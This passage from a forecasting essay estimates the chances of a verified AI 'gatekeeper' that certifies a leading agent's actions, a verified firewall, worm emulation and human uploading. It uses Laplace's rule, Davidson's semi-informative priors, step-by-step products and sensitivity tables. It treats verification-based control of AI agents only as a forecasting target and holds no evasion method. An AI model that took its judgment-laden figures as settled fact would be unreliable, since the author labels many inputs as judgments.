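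| A verifier produces certificates fast enough for a leading AI agent | 50% | Researchers can turn the map into a working model | 30% |
| A national grid runs the system for a year | 30% | Computers run the model at human speed | 80% |
| Six months of attacks find no harmful action that it allows | 50% | The emulation passes the memory and research tests | 50% |
| **All four** | **1.5%** | **All four** | **1.2%** |

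Both products are well below the estimates from history. This method tends to give answers that are too low, partly because people forget that the steps are correlated. Suppose a project has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of completing all four is 6 percent. Now suppose the field is equally likely to be easy, so that each step has an 80 percent chance, or hard, so that each has a 20 percent chance. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of completing all four is

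0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 21 percent.

Better AI could make all the steps easier in this way. Someone who estimates each step's probability without assuming the earlier ones succeeded will miss this effect.

Davidson gives an extreme example of what assuming independence implies. Under Laplace's rule, after 64 failed years, a goal with one part left has a 20 percent chance of completion in the next 16 years. If three independent parts are left, the chance is 0.8 percent. It would still be 0.8 percent if researchers had already finished 997 parts out of 1,000, because assuming independence means learning nothing from those successes.

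A step can also have alternative methods, like the Manhattan Project's five production methods. A second independent way of writing a world model, with the same 20 percent chance, would raise that step's probability to 36 percent and the gatekeeper's product from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high.

Neither method is clearly better for these goals, so giving them equal weight is a fair compromise. For example, multiplying the two sets of odds together and taking the square root gives about 3 percent for both the gatekeeper and the upload. Equal weighting is also a judgment, and a forecaster who distrusts lists of steps should stay nearer 5 or 6 percent.

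### The modest versions

A verified firewall resembles programs whose results somebody has counted, so its estimate can start from the 55 percent for DARPA's nine more ordinary programs, or odds of 6 to 5. A checklist score of 6½ might justify a likelihood ratio of 2, though that ratio is a judgment. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 12 to 5, or 71 percent.

But DARPA's programs had ten years to succeed, while the firewall must be built and used for six months by the end of 2028. If we judge that a third of eventual successes would come that soon, the chance falls to 24 percent. As a check, we can multiply three assumed chances. We assume a 60 percent chance that a team builds the firewall in time with AI writing most of the proof, a 35 percent chance that a suitable company then runs it for six months, and a 70 percent chance that it survives the checks and attacks, which gives 15 percent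 overall. Weighting the two methods equally gives the firewall about a 19 percent chance of success by the end of 2028, though it is more likely than not to succeed within ten years.

The DARPA rate also applies to a single program, whereas the claim comes true if any team succeeds. If two independent teams each had a 24 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 42 percent. Davidson's formula doesn't need this correction, because it already treats each year as an attempt by the whole field.

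The worm model has no counted class, so it needs Davidson's formula. Nemaload and OpenWorm began around 2011, which gives 15 failed years, and the claim allows six more. A worm has about 300 neurons, so its first-trial probability should be much higher than a human's. A judgment of 1/20 gives

6 / (6 + 15 + 19) = 15 percent.

The middling checklist score leaves this unchanged. Under the formula, fifteen years of failure would keep the estimate below 6/21, or 29 percent, even if the first-trial probability were close to 1. Because OpenWorm had little money, an optimist might count its history as only five years of serious effort, which would raise the estimate from 15 to 20 percent.

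For the check by steps, suppose researchers have a 50 percent chance of getting the necessary recordings and map from a single worm, and a model then has a 20 percent chance of predicting the held-back recordings well enough. Multiplying these gives 10 percent. Weighting the two methods equally gives the worm claim about a 12 percent chance of being met by the end of 2032. The worm is far simpler than a human brain, but its claim has a much earlier deadline and a demanding test.

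### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the adjusted estimates of 5 and 6 percent for the full goals, before the check by steps, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are judgments too.

| Input changed | Gatekeeper | Human upload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% |
| First-trial probability: 1/1,000 to 1/50 | 0.5–9% | 0.7–10% |
| Growth in research effort: 2% to 12% a year | 2–13% | 3–16% |
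| Checklist ratio: 1/4 to 1 | 2–9% | 3–11% |
| Time allowed: half to double | 2–9% | 3–11% |
| Independent breakthroughs needed: two or one, with the same chance in a century | 2–5% | 6% |
| Failed years: 50 or none for the gatekeeper, 30 or none for the upload | 3–5% | 5–7% |

The row for research effort uses another of Davidson's ideas, which is to count each increase of about 4 percent in the number of researchers as one attempt. A scientific field typically grows by that much in a year, according to the summary from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published his work. A field growing at 12 percent a year therefore makes about three attempts a year, or thirty in ten years. If AI systems did much of the research, effective effort could grow even faster, and the estimates would then exceed the highest in that row.

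The first-trial probability matters most. Moving it across the range in the table changes the gatekeeper's chance by a factor of about 18, while no other input changes it by more than a factor of about six. The exact number of failed years hardly matters, because a forecaster who expects a goal to take a century or more learns little from another decade of failure. Whether emulation research began in 2008 or 1996 therefore makes little difference, but better evidence about how often fields reach goals this ambitious could change the answer severalfold.

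The estimates for the modest claims are sensitive to different assumptions. If two-thirds of successful firewall programs could meet the 2028 deadline, the estimate from history would rise from 24 to 47 percent, and if only a sixth could, it would fall to 12 percent. For the worm, the estimate from history is 5 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 24 percent with a first-trial probability of 1/5.
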